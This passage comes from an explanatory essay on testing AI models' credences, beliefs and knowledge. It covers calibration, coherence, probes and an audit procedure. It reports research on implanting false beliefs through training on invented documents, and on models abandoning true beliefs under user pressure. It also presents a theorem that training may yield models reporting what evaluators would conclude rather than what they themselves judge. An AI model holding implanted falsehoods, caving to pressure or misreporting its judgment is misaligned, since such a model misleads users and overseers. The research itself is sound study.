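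ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The following invented example has 200 answers in three groups.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 88 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 0.75 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.55 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The error is 0.035 + 0 + 0.020 = 0.055. An error this small doesn't show that a model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Because 151 of the 200 answers are correct, a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.755 would have an error of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes this problem.

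Researchers therefore often also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence given and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.163, while the one that always gives 0.755 scores 0.185. Problems similar to this loophole occur in practice. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version further trained on human preferences, using agreement among samples as the measure of confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one also fell, from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance.

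Recent results vary widely between models and tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and accuracy for five reasoning models, among them DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.48 for the other models. A high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence, because every stated confidence could be 10 points too high and still rise and fall with accuracy. Overconfidence grew as one of the paper's tasks became harder.

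*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured calibration error at models' highest confidence level on a task of filling gaps in proofs. The error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude 4.5 Opus and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1, and other models were badly overconfident at that level. Newer models are not always well calibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester.

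Training can greatly improve calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), it cut a model's calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 0.345 to 0.358. The model's Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. It would have scored about 0.23 by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, so it had not just learnt to state a lower number every time.

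### What calibration cannot show about one answer

An answer from the group with a stated confidence of 0.95 might recur in only 7 of 10 new samples, and answers in this group are right 88% of the time. The system's confidence in that answer could therefore be put at 0.95, 0.7 or 0.88, depending on whether it is measured by stated confidence, agreement among samples or the group's accuracy.

The 0.88 is a reasonable credence for an observer who knows only that the answer came from this group, not a measure of the system's confidence. The other two figures are both candidate measures of that confidence, and the difference between them is probably not just chance. If the model had a 0.95 probability of giving this answer on each run, it would give it seven times or fewer in only about 1.2% of sets of ten. But someone who reran all 100 answers and picked out the least stable should expect to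 find about one like this by chance, and should take more samples before drawing any conclusion from it.

If the gap persists, the auditor has no good reason to average the two figures or to call either one the system's real confidence. The auditor can report that the model output a confidence of 0.95 and repeated the answer in 70% of runs, but neither figure justifies calling the model certain.

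Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so better calibration would not settle the matter. A single answer has no success rate to compare with the model's 0.95, because it is either right or wrong. The same answer also belongs to many sets. Suppose 50 of the 100 answers were about capitals and all were right, while the other 50 were about dates and 38 were right. The model's 0.95 would then be too low for capitals and much too high for dates. Matta and colleagues point out more generally that calibration always depends on the set of questions.

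Calibration also compares confidence with the truth, but someone can be psychologically certain of something false. The model may have had just as little doubt about its 12 wrong answers as about its 88 right ones. Even if 95 of the 100 had been right, the model might only have been imitating a careful expert.

### Whether the measures track credences

Keeling and Street argue that all three measures could fail even if models have credences. A measurement is evidence of a credence only if there is reason to expect the credence to affect it, and they find no adequate reason for any of the three. A single stated figure is one of several the model might have produced. Repeated sampling can avoid the distortions of temperature and top-p, but nobody has explained why the remaining frequencies should reflect degrees of belief. Token probabilities apply to words, and none of the rules for converting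 them into credences about propositions works. They conclude that attributions of credence based on these methods may be generally false.

Measures of a system's confidence are not independent, because the network's output probabilities and the sampling settings affect both what the model states and how often it repeats an answer. Agreement between two measures is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate instruments would be.

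Some of these worries have partial answers. Keeling and Street themselves accept that if a model states figures close to 95% in nearly all of a hundred runs, we can plausibly infer that it is about 95% sure. People's reports of their own confidence also vary, but nobody concludes that those reports are worthless. Grouping answers by meaning stops synonyms from counting as different answers, although it doesn't explain why a model's answers should vary with its doubts.

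*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that language models have credences and that these ought to obey the laws of probability. It relies on the philosopher James Joyce's proof that if a set of credences breaks those laws, some other set that obeys them will have a better Brier score however the world turns out. The proof gives models trained to be truthful a reason to have credences that obey the laws, but it doesn't show that a particular test has measured those credences.

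A more direct reply would identify a mechanism. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* interprets its results as evidence that the model already has a signal of confidence before calibration training, and that training improves how well the model translates this signal into stated numbers. If that is right, the numbers can at least reflect something inside the model. But a credence should also affect the model's other reasoning, and a signal that an answer is likely to be correct might not. Evidence that stated probabilities predict a model's decisions would therefore help.

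The sceptical argument seems stronger as a reason against treating any one of these numbers as the model's credence than as a reason to ignore them all. People used thermometers before they understood heat, and learnt to trust them partly by checking whether the readings were consistent with one another. Researchers can similarly check whether a model's probabilities are consistent.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

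Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain should have a credence of 0.3 that it won't. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* by Freedman and Toni (2025), seven models gave probabilities for uncertain claims, their negations, and more specific and more general versions of them. Their answers were often inconsistent. When GPT-4o was asked directly, its probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to more than 0.10 above or below 1 in 59% of cases. It rated the more specific claim as less likely than the original only 66% of the time, though this test was strict because giving both claims the same rounded figure counted as a failure. None of the models is newer than 2024.

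GPT-5 did far better in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026). The researchers asked it how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win various states in 2020, using questions that people had answered in an earlier study. The two probabilities for a state should add up to 1, but people's totals were off by 0.248 on average and GPT-5's by 0.00004. GPT-5 wrongly rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone in 18.8% of such judgments, compared with 58.5% for people.

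But GPT-5's input included its seven most recent answers. The single-state questions came first and there were only six of them, so when it gave Biden's probability in a state after Trump's, or the reverse, the earlier answer was still in its input. Its near-perfect score may show only that it can subtract that answer from 100.

Andrews and Sarkar avoided this in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) by asking each question in a separate session. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on various stocks and treated the probabilities as prices for bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. One model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to the range covering both. A bettor could buy a $1 ticket on each of the two parts for a total of 78.33 cents, sell a $1 ticket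 on the whole range for 81.67 cents, and keep the difference whatever the outcome.

The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence describes a model's responses, which may not match its beliefs. Coherence also doesn't indicate accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

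The way researchers extract a probability can change the direction of the error. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the model Qwen3.8-27B whether each of three labels applied to a text, and separately whether it did not. They used both the probability of the first token and a probability the model stated. The probabilities for the two questions should add up to 1, but the total was off by an average of 0.293 with token probabilities and 0.122 with stated ones. By token probability, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. By stated probability, it more often answered "yes" to both.

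The model gave an average token probability of 0.11 that the label "entailment" applied and 0.42 that it did not. Its credence that the label did not apply would therefore be 0.42 or 0.89, depending on which question the researcher asked. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, did better, with an average miss of 0.064, but its probabilities for the three labels still added up to 1.14 on average.

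Extreme answers can make a model look more coherent than it is. If a model states a confidence of 1 in everything, its confidence in a two-step answer will equal the product of its confidence in each step, because 1 = 1 × 1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) acknowledges that larger models appeared more coherent at least partly because they gave more extreme probabilities.

Matta and colleagues found this effect in the stated confidence of a Qwen reasoning model, and then measured confidence by agreement among 16 samples instead. They compared two-step questions, such as where the director of *Fight Club* was born, with easier one-step versions, such as where David Fincher was born. Anyone who can answer the first correctly can answer the second, yet the model's confidence was lower on the easier question in 31% of cases. With only 16 samples, chance will have produced some of these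 reversals. The rest could mean that the model's credences are incoherent, or that agreement among samples doesn't measure them. In either case, it would be a mistake to treat these numbers as the credences of a coherent believer.

### Whether "I am certain" matches the other measures

Researchers have to turn wording into a number before they can compare it with other measures. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had five people rate sentences from 0 to 100 for confidence. One that began "I'm positive that" averaged 90, and one that began "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55. A flat statement with no hedge averaged about 78, so a model's answer can sound quite confident even if it contains no words about confidence.

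Researchers can then compare how decisive each assertion sounds with how consistently the model repeats it. A widely used score for this comparison is 1 when the wording exactly matches the agreement among samples. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains that a score of 0.5 means the two are unrelated, as when a model sounds equally sure of everything. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. "I am certain" in a transcript is therefore poor evidence that the model would give the same answer again. The wording may still reflect the model's credence accurately, because agreement among samples may be a poor measure of credence.

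Some models may not reliably distinguish words such as "must" and "may". *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* by Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) tests this with stories in which a toy is hidden in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "has to" be in the third, and if it rules out only one, the toy "may" be there. Small open models chose the right expression 51% to 72% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Models about ten times larger scored 80% to 95%. The models did worse when "may" or "might" was correct, so their mistakes tended towards the stronger word. A "must" from one of the smaller models could be a poor choice of word rather than a sign of confidence.

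Instructions can also affect a model's wording. One prompt in *MetaFaith* (2025), a paper on making models' language match their internal uncertainty, states that the model has "a perfect internal model of epistemic certainty" and must choose its hedges accordingly. An auditor who finds "I am certain" in a transcript should therefore check whether the developer instructed the model to sound confident.

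## Testing whether a system believes something

A single answer is weak evidence of belief because it can have many causes. Suppose a delivery company's planning agent, built on a language model, writes that Mill Bridge is closed. It may have picked this up from a traffic report and be ready to plan around it, or it may be guessing, playing along with the user, or giving the kind of answer that people rewarded during training. These explanations fit the sentence equally well but would lead to different behavior when someone rewords the question, asks whether the buses will be late, or wants a parcel delivered across the river, so a test of belief needs many responses.

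With people, researchers can also offer a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and infer which the person thinks more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't collect the dollar and might not care about it. They doubt that anyone could find a model's stable beliefs from its behaviour alone, partly because models don't plan ahead or act in the world. That description fits the chatbots of 2024 better than the agents in the 2026 security incidents. But researchers can read every activation in a network, change any of them, and start again from exactly the same state, which they can't do with a person.

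### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, a pattern in the activations that would mark a sentence as true or false and help determine what the model writes. They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires that what a probe reads from the pattern be mostly true, at least on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that passed this test on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, close to chance. The probes had found something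 that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. Adding negations removes one such coincidence, but others are harder to remove because testers can only use sentences whose truth is settled, and most of those are also easy to verify online.

Coherence requires the readings to be logically consistent, or to obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees. They should also stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. A tester can compare "the cup is to the right of the dog" with "the dog is to the left of the cup" without knowing where the cup is. A representation fails if it marks both a claim and its negation as true. A representation of what most Westerners believe could pass without being a representation of truth, because those beliefs are roughly coherent too.

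Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's beliefs to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about plants. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in the activations that marks truth seemed to differ even between positive and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. They acknowledge that a model might track truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could then read its beliefs on a new subject.

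The use condition requires the model to rely on the representation when it works out what to write. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers could shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If it now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. If it still recommends the umbrella, the representation fails this condition. Use is the hardest condition to test thoroughly, because what a belief makes a system do depends on its goals. For example, a system can use true beliefs to inform people or to deceive them.

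Beliefs can be false, so the accuracy condition looks odd at first. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that it might be philosophically better to require only that beliefs be reasonable given the model's training, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Their conditions are most useful for checking a probe, because one that meets them on settled questions is a better candidate for finding false beliefs elsewhere.

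### Predicting some responses from others

Behaviour can provide stronger evidence than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single hidden number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the model's statements and decisions about that case.

Nine models received 500 cases in each of three domains. They had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, the models produced 16 outputs in response to separate prompts. One was a numerical probability, two were choices from a five-point scale, and 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

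Twelve of the decisions came in three framings that ought to be equivalent. The first was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. The second described missing a case as twice as bad as a needless screening. The third offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. Anyone who maximises the expected result should apply the same threshold, a one-third probability of disease, to all three.

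The hidden number, z, lies between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision j, the chance of a yes depends on z as follows:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The value of α sets the point at which the model becomes more likely to say yes than no, and β sets how sharply it switches. If β is 4 and the switch comes at z = 0.2, the model says yes about 4% of the time when z is 0.1 and about 90% of the time when z is 0.3. The model's stated probability varies randomly around z. The equation also requires a yes to become more likely as the degree of belief rises. Without restrictions of this kind, one number could in principle encode any behaviour, so a good fit would mean nothing.

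Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. In the held-out cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgments alone and used it to predict all 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability judgments. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, with 0.5 expected by chance. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' responses. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing more flexible curves, made almost no difference.

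The predictions also held in situations the equations had not been fitted to. The researchers fitted the equations on two framings and predicted the third, did the same with domains, and then combined both tests. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in nearly the right order and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For less capable models, the predictions became significantly less accurate.

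For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other responses. This is some evidence that a model's stated probability is connected with other things it does. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take the same action under an equivalent rule. Their decisions therefore depended on a shared degree of belief, but the models didn't consistently use it as a probability.

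Smolin and Wilder also tested whether beliefs change during reasoning. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, and sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in answers to the same case. Responses that followed the same reasoning as a decision also generally predicted it better than responses that followed different reasoning. Two runs of one model can therefore reach different beliefs from the same facts, which supports treating the running instance as the default subject.

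These results are strong evidence against the view that capable models respond to each prompt without any underlying consistency, but they do not show that z is a belief. A hospital's risk formula, connected to the same decision rules, would produce a perfect z, and few people would say that the formula believes anything. An interpretationist could exclude the formula for the same reasons as ELIZA. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

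The prompts also limit what the experiment can show. Each was an explicit question about the event, or about a decision that depended on it, with an instruction to reason first, so a capable model might have worked out a fresh estimate each time. The experiment does not test whether a belief would affect the model's conduct in a long task where nobody had raised the subject.

### Choices that do not match stated reasons

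A model's choices can be predictable even when it gives a poor account of the reasons for them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested four models on pairs of options described by four attributes. Two drugs, for example, might each be rated low, medium or high in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, with neither drug better on everything. The model chose one and named the attribute that had mattered most. For each model and each theme, such as drugs, the researchers fitted a regression to choices on 400 problems to estimate the weight of each attribute, then tested the regression on 100 new problems.

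The regression correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on the new problems. But in only 61.0% of cases had the model named as its reason the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice. Mismatches were more common when the two leading attributes contributed almost equally (42.0%) than when one was clearly ahead (11.0%).

To find out whether the regression or the model's own explanation was the better guide to its choices, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the two disagreed and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute the regression had picked out changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. Still, the models weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute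 in at most 0.3% of cases.

Freedman and Toni describe this as a weak, "superficial" form of belief. They seem to have measured something closer to a set of priorities than to belief in a proposition, so their results don't conflict with those of Smolin and Wilder. But the results are evidence against treating a model's explanation as a record of the belief behind its choice. When a model says "I chose B because it is safer", safety may be a sensible reason for choosing B but not what led the model to choose it.

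### Whether a belief survives pressure

A belief that disappears whenever someone objects to it does little to explain conduct. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested models on five propositions they might be expected to hold on to, because much else depends on them or because they fit well with other knowledge. Each conversation began with a false claim: that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that the Earth is flat, or that 2 + 2 = 5. After the model rejected the claim, the user kept pressing it for 20 turns. Some messages appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model trained on text has no real knowledge and so cannot be sure of anything, or used the model's earlier concessions against it. None of the messages was meant to offer evidence about the proposition itself.

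All eight models tested in October 2025 gave way, typically within 3 to 8 turns. Eight successors tested in February 2026 did better, and some resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked on earlier models. But they all still gave way somewhere, often by conceding an abstract point about the limits of their knowledge and then applying it to the fact in question.

Sokol and colleagues scored the models severely. They ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure at a given turn if it happened in any run, so a model that fails at that turn one time in five would be recorded as failing about two times in three. They also counted suspending judgment as a failure, along with endorsing the falsehood, and had no human participants for comparison. A model might also have gone along with the user without saying so, as someone may confess to a crime after a long interrogation while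 still believing she is innocent. The results are good evidence that these commitments could be shaken, but much weaker evidence that the models never held them.

Some beliefs are probably easier to shift than others, even when a model is equally confident in them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. They define the stability of a belief P as the share of other propositions x that leave it standing:

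γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (total number of x)

Here x ranges over all the other propositions in the test that the model does not disbelieve, and t is the lowest probability it gives to anything it believes. If there are 200 values of x and the probability of P stays above t given 176 of them, P's stability is 0.88.

Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities with probes in 12 open models, using sentences of the form "Given x, P". The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. The probability of a belief on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

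They then paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, and had a user disagree with the model three times about each one. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of them, and entirely below zero in one. The measure counted movement in either direction, including when a belief became stronger under challenge. These results suggest that stability matters, but they aren't enough to predict how a particular belief will respond to a challenge. Stability also isn't a virtue in itself, since a stable belief can be wrong.

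### Facts that researchers have implanted

Testers seldom know in advance what a model believes, so they can't easily tell whether their tests work. One way around this is to implant a false claim in the model and see which tests the claim passes. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this with 24 false facts, mostly in the model Llama 3.3 70B. They used three methods: a persuasive system prompt, direct edits to the network, and further training on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true.

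One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested how widely the model applied the claim by asking for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery kitchen and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tested how firmly the model held the claim by warning it that it had been trained on something false, asking it to find errors in a text containing the claim, and having another model argue against the claim over four turns.

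Prompted models used the claims in their work but often abandoned them under challenge. Edited models did poorly overall. Models trained on documents applied the claims widely and usually defended them, except when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A tester who had set only the physics problems would have concluded that the model believed it. Checking that a model acts on a claim isn't enough, because following a premise, as the prompted models did, can look like believing it.

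Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce one model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document, and then tested it on facts it had never seen. They counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, which nearly always cited the prompt when it acted on a fact. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Under repeated challenge, the beliefs were still weaker than those produced by training a separate model on each fact.

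The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on a fact without mentioning its source. Scores improved on some tests, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that training on one of their own measures makes that measure harder to trust. Consistency is likewise harder to trust as evidence of belief when a developer has trained the model to give consistent answers.

### What probes and other internal evidence add

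Evidence from inside a model can help distinguish a belief from a well-rehearsed performance, but it can also mislead. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to distinguish true from false statements of general knowledge and applied them to the implanted claims. For all but the most implausible claims, the probes usually classified the implanted version as true and the real fact as false. This happened with both prompted models and models trained on documents, although the prompted models often abandoned the claims when challenged. The probe results alone would have made the two kinds of model look much more alike than they were.

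In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues checked whether any probe could learn to tell the implanted falsehoods from truths. They trained probes on a mixture of implanted and ordinary facts in a smaller model, and tested each probe on a subject it had not seen. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted with documents. However, the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have been detecting traces of that. The result therefore doesn't show that the model secretly disbelieved the claims that the probes detected.

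Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool, a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a network into the words they point towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model was answering. In the original model, these words appeared far more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the trained model, they appeared about as strongly for a false fact in the marked part of the prompt as for a true one. This makes it less likely that the model was internally labelling the claim as false while acting on it, though the lack of such a signal doesn't amount to believing the claim.

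Williams and colleagues explain that a representation, in the philosophical sense, is an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so guide its behaviour. A probe alone cannot show that a component has this function. Williams and colleagues also argue that studying behaviour, especially where it breaks down, can help researchers work out what to look for inside the system. If the planning agent avoids Mill Bridge only when a message contains the word "closed", and ignores "shut for repairs", researchers should look for a reaction to the word before they look for a representation of the bridge.

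### Why training cannot guarantee an honest report

Developers would need fewer of these tests if they could train a model to report its beliefs honestly and then ask it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee honest reports. The paper calls an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it states what the system considers most probable. For example, a football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman may give a decision that is honest but not truthful.

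Their example is a model that learns to say whether computer code is correct. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs and gets every label right. A model that reports its own judgment could score 1,000 out of 1,000, but so could a model that predicts what the engineer would say, so the training results can't distinguish the two. If both are then given a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first model says the code is faulty, while the second says it is fine, even though it may have detected the bug too.

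The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that feedback depends only on the model's behaviour and on what the evaluator can observe. It also assumes that training does not favour any of the models that perform optimally on the training data over the others, and that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Under these assumptions, training may produce a model that reports what the evaluator would conclude, even where the model assigns a higher probability to something else. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict. In that case, every model that performs optimally in all situations will report the evaluator's conclusions.

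The paper's title is stronger than its main result. The result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not show that training will produce a dishonest model or that nobody can discover what a model believes. The most disputable assumption is that training favours neither of the two kinds of model, since real training methods may favour one. The result also doesn't cover feedback based on a model's activations, but rewarding a model for a particular internal reading could make that reading unreliable as evidence, much as extra training did to Sutradhar and Roger's behavioural measure. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers represent the world using the same variables, which may not be true of very advanced systems.

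Even if a model has a perfect record on questions people can check, an auditor can't conclude that it is honest about questions they can't check, which often include questions about its own beliefs.

### A procedure for auditors

The steps below test whether the planning agent believes that Mill Bridge is closed. Each step needs repeated runs, along with comparison runs in which the agent never receives the traffic report. If the agent avoids the bridge in the comparison runs too, its route is not evidence that it believes the bridge is closed.

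1. Vary the wording. Ask in separate conversations whether the bridge is closed, whether it is open, and whether a van could cross it today. Answers that change with the phrasing count against the belief.
2. Test implications. Ask which buses will be late, or how long an ambulance would take to reach the far bank, without mentioning the closure.
3. Apply pressure. Have a user insist that the bridge is open without giving any reason. In other runs, supply an official notice that it has reopened. An agent that believed the traffic report should hold firm in the first case and change its answer in the second.
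4. Check action. Give the agent parcels to deliver on both banks and see which route it plans, without asking what it thinks about the bridge.
5. Compare the results with internal evidence. Train a probe on statements about other roads, including negated ones, and see how it classifies the statement that Mill Bridge is closed. Then alter the representation it has found and see whether the route changes. An auditor who has no access to the activations can still carry out the other four steps, but should state in the report that this one is missing.

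## Testing whether a system knows something

Suppose the planning agent passes all these tests, and the auditors conclude that it believes Mill Bridge is closed. Before saying that it knows this, they also have to establish that the bridge is closed and that the agent isn't right merely by luck. They can check the bridge by going to look at it, but luck is harder to rule out. For example, the agent may have relied on last year's report of a closure that has since ended, while a broken-down lorry happens to have closed the bridge today. Its belief would then be true, but like Smith's belief about the ten coins, it would not be knowledge. Philosophers disagree about what rules out luck, so they would also disagree about what to test.

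### Five definitions and their tests

In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. They count a model as believing a proposition if it gives that proposition high confidence compared with the alternatives.

The true-belief definition comes from Crispin Sartwell, who holds that a lucky guess isn't knowledge because a guess isn't a belief. A real belief belongs to a system of beliefs, so a model knows p if and only if p is true, the model believes p, it believes everything that follows from p, and it believes nothing that implies p is false. To test this, an auditor asks the model about p and then about a large sample of its consequences and possible contradictions. Taken literally, the definition is far too strict, because nobody believes everything that follows from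 their beliefs. Sampling makes it usable, but the auditor has to decide how many questions are enough.

The justification definition is the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. For a model, it requires that someone can find a justification for the belief. An auditor could trace the model's answer to training documents that clearly state p, or check a chain of reasoning that leads to the answer.

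Linda Zagzebski's virtue definition of knowledge requires a true belief that the believer reached by aiming at the truth. To apply this to a model, Fierro and colleagues suggest checking whether the belief came from reliable training data and whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable data. If the information was in the prompt, researchers would have to show that the model used it. Some researchers already discard correct answers that a model can still give after they remove essential parts of the question, because those answers are probably guesses.

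Under the prediction definition, which Fierro and colleagues take from J. L. Austin, a belief is knowledge if it helps the believer make correct and relevant predictions. The test is similar to the one for true belief, but it covers only relevant consequences and allows some errors. A model that knows Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami should also say that he lives in Miami, but it needn't get every remote consequence right.

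Under the remaining definition, a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", a store someone could read to find out what the model knows. If the bank is everything the model would say, knowing is the same as asserting. Fierro and colleagues knew of nobody who had found a separate store of knowledge inside a language model, and recommend using the other definitions.

Three of the definitions were tried on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, using the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but it also said that mammals do not lay eggs.

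| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | Does not know | If platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't, platypuses aren't mammals |
| Justification | Knows | Asked to explain step by step, the model correctly matched platypuses to the features of mammals |
| Prediction | Knows | "Mammals do not lay eggs" conflicts with the proposition but is right in most cases |

The failure on true belief is open to question. When people say that mammals don't lay eggs or that birds fly, they don't mean that there are no exceptions. In its longer explanation, the same model wrote that monotremes, the group that includes platypuses, are mammals that lay eggs. The contradiction might have disappeared if the researchers had asked whether any mammal lays eggs.

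The model's pass on justification is also doubtful. It wrote its explanation because someone asked for one, and the reasons it gave may have had nothing to do with its original answer. Fierro and colleagues themselves caution that reasoning steps need checking before they count as a justification.

### What Nozick and Williamson proposed

Fierro and colleagues attribute the justification definition to Robert Nozick and the knowledge bank to Timothy Williamson. Both attributions are doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) lists Nozick's 1981 account under the sensitivity condition (if p had been false, S wouldn't have believed it), which is a different idea from justified true belief. Fierro and colleagues also describe Gettier's 1963 paper as a challenge to Nozick's definition, although it appeared 18 years before Nozick's account.

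Williamson holds that knowledge is basic and that philosophers can't analyse it into belief plus other ingredients. But Fierro and colleagues also make truth relative to the agent, and their definition would let a model "know" a falsehood that had got into its knowledge bank. The encyclopedia lists Williamson under a condition called safety, which requires that if an agent were to believe a claim, the claim would be true. Objections to the knowledge bank therefore don't count against Williamson's view.

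To test sensitivity, an auditor could rerun the planning agent with the bridge open and accurately reported as open, and see whether the agent still believes the bridge is closed. To test safety, the auditor could make small changes that might easily have happened, such as putting an outdated report at the top of the search results, and check that the bridge really is closed whenever the agent concludes that it is. These tests suit facts that an agent learns from its input. It is much less clear how to test whether a model would still believe that platypuses are mammals if they weren't, because that belief comes from training and nobody can train a model in a world where they aren't.

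### What philosophers and computer scientists thought in 2024

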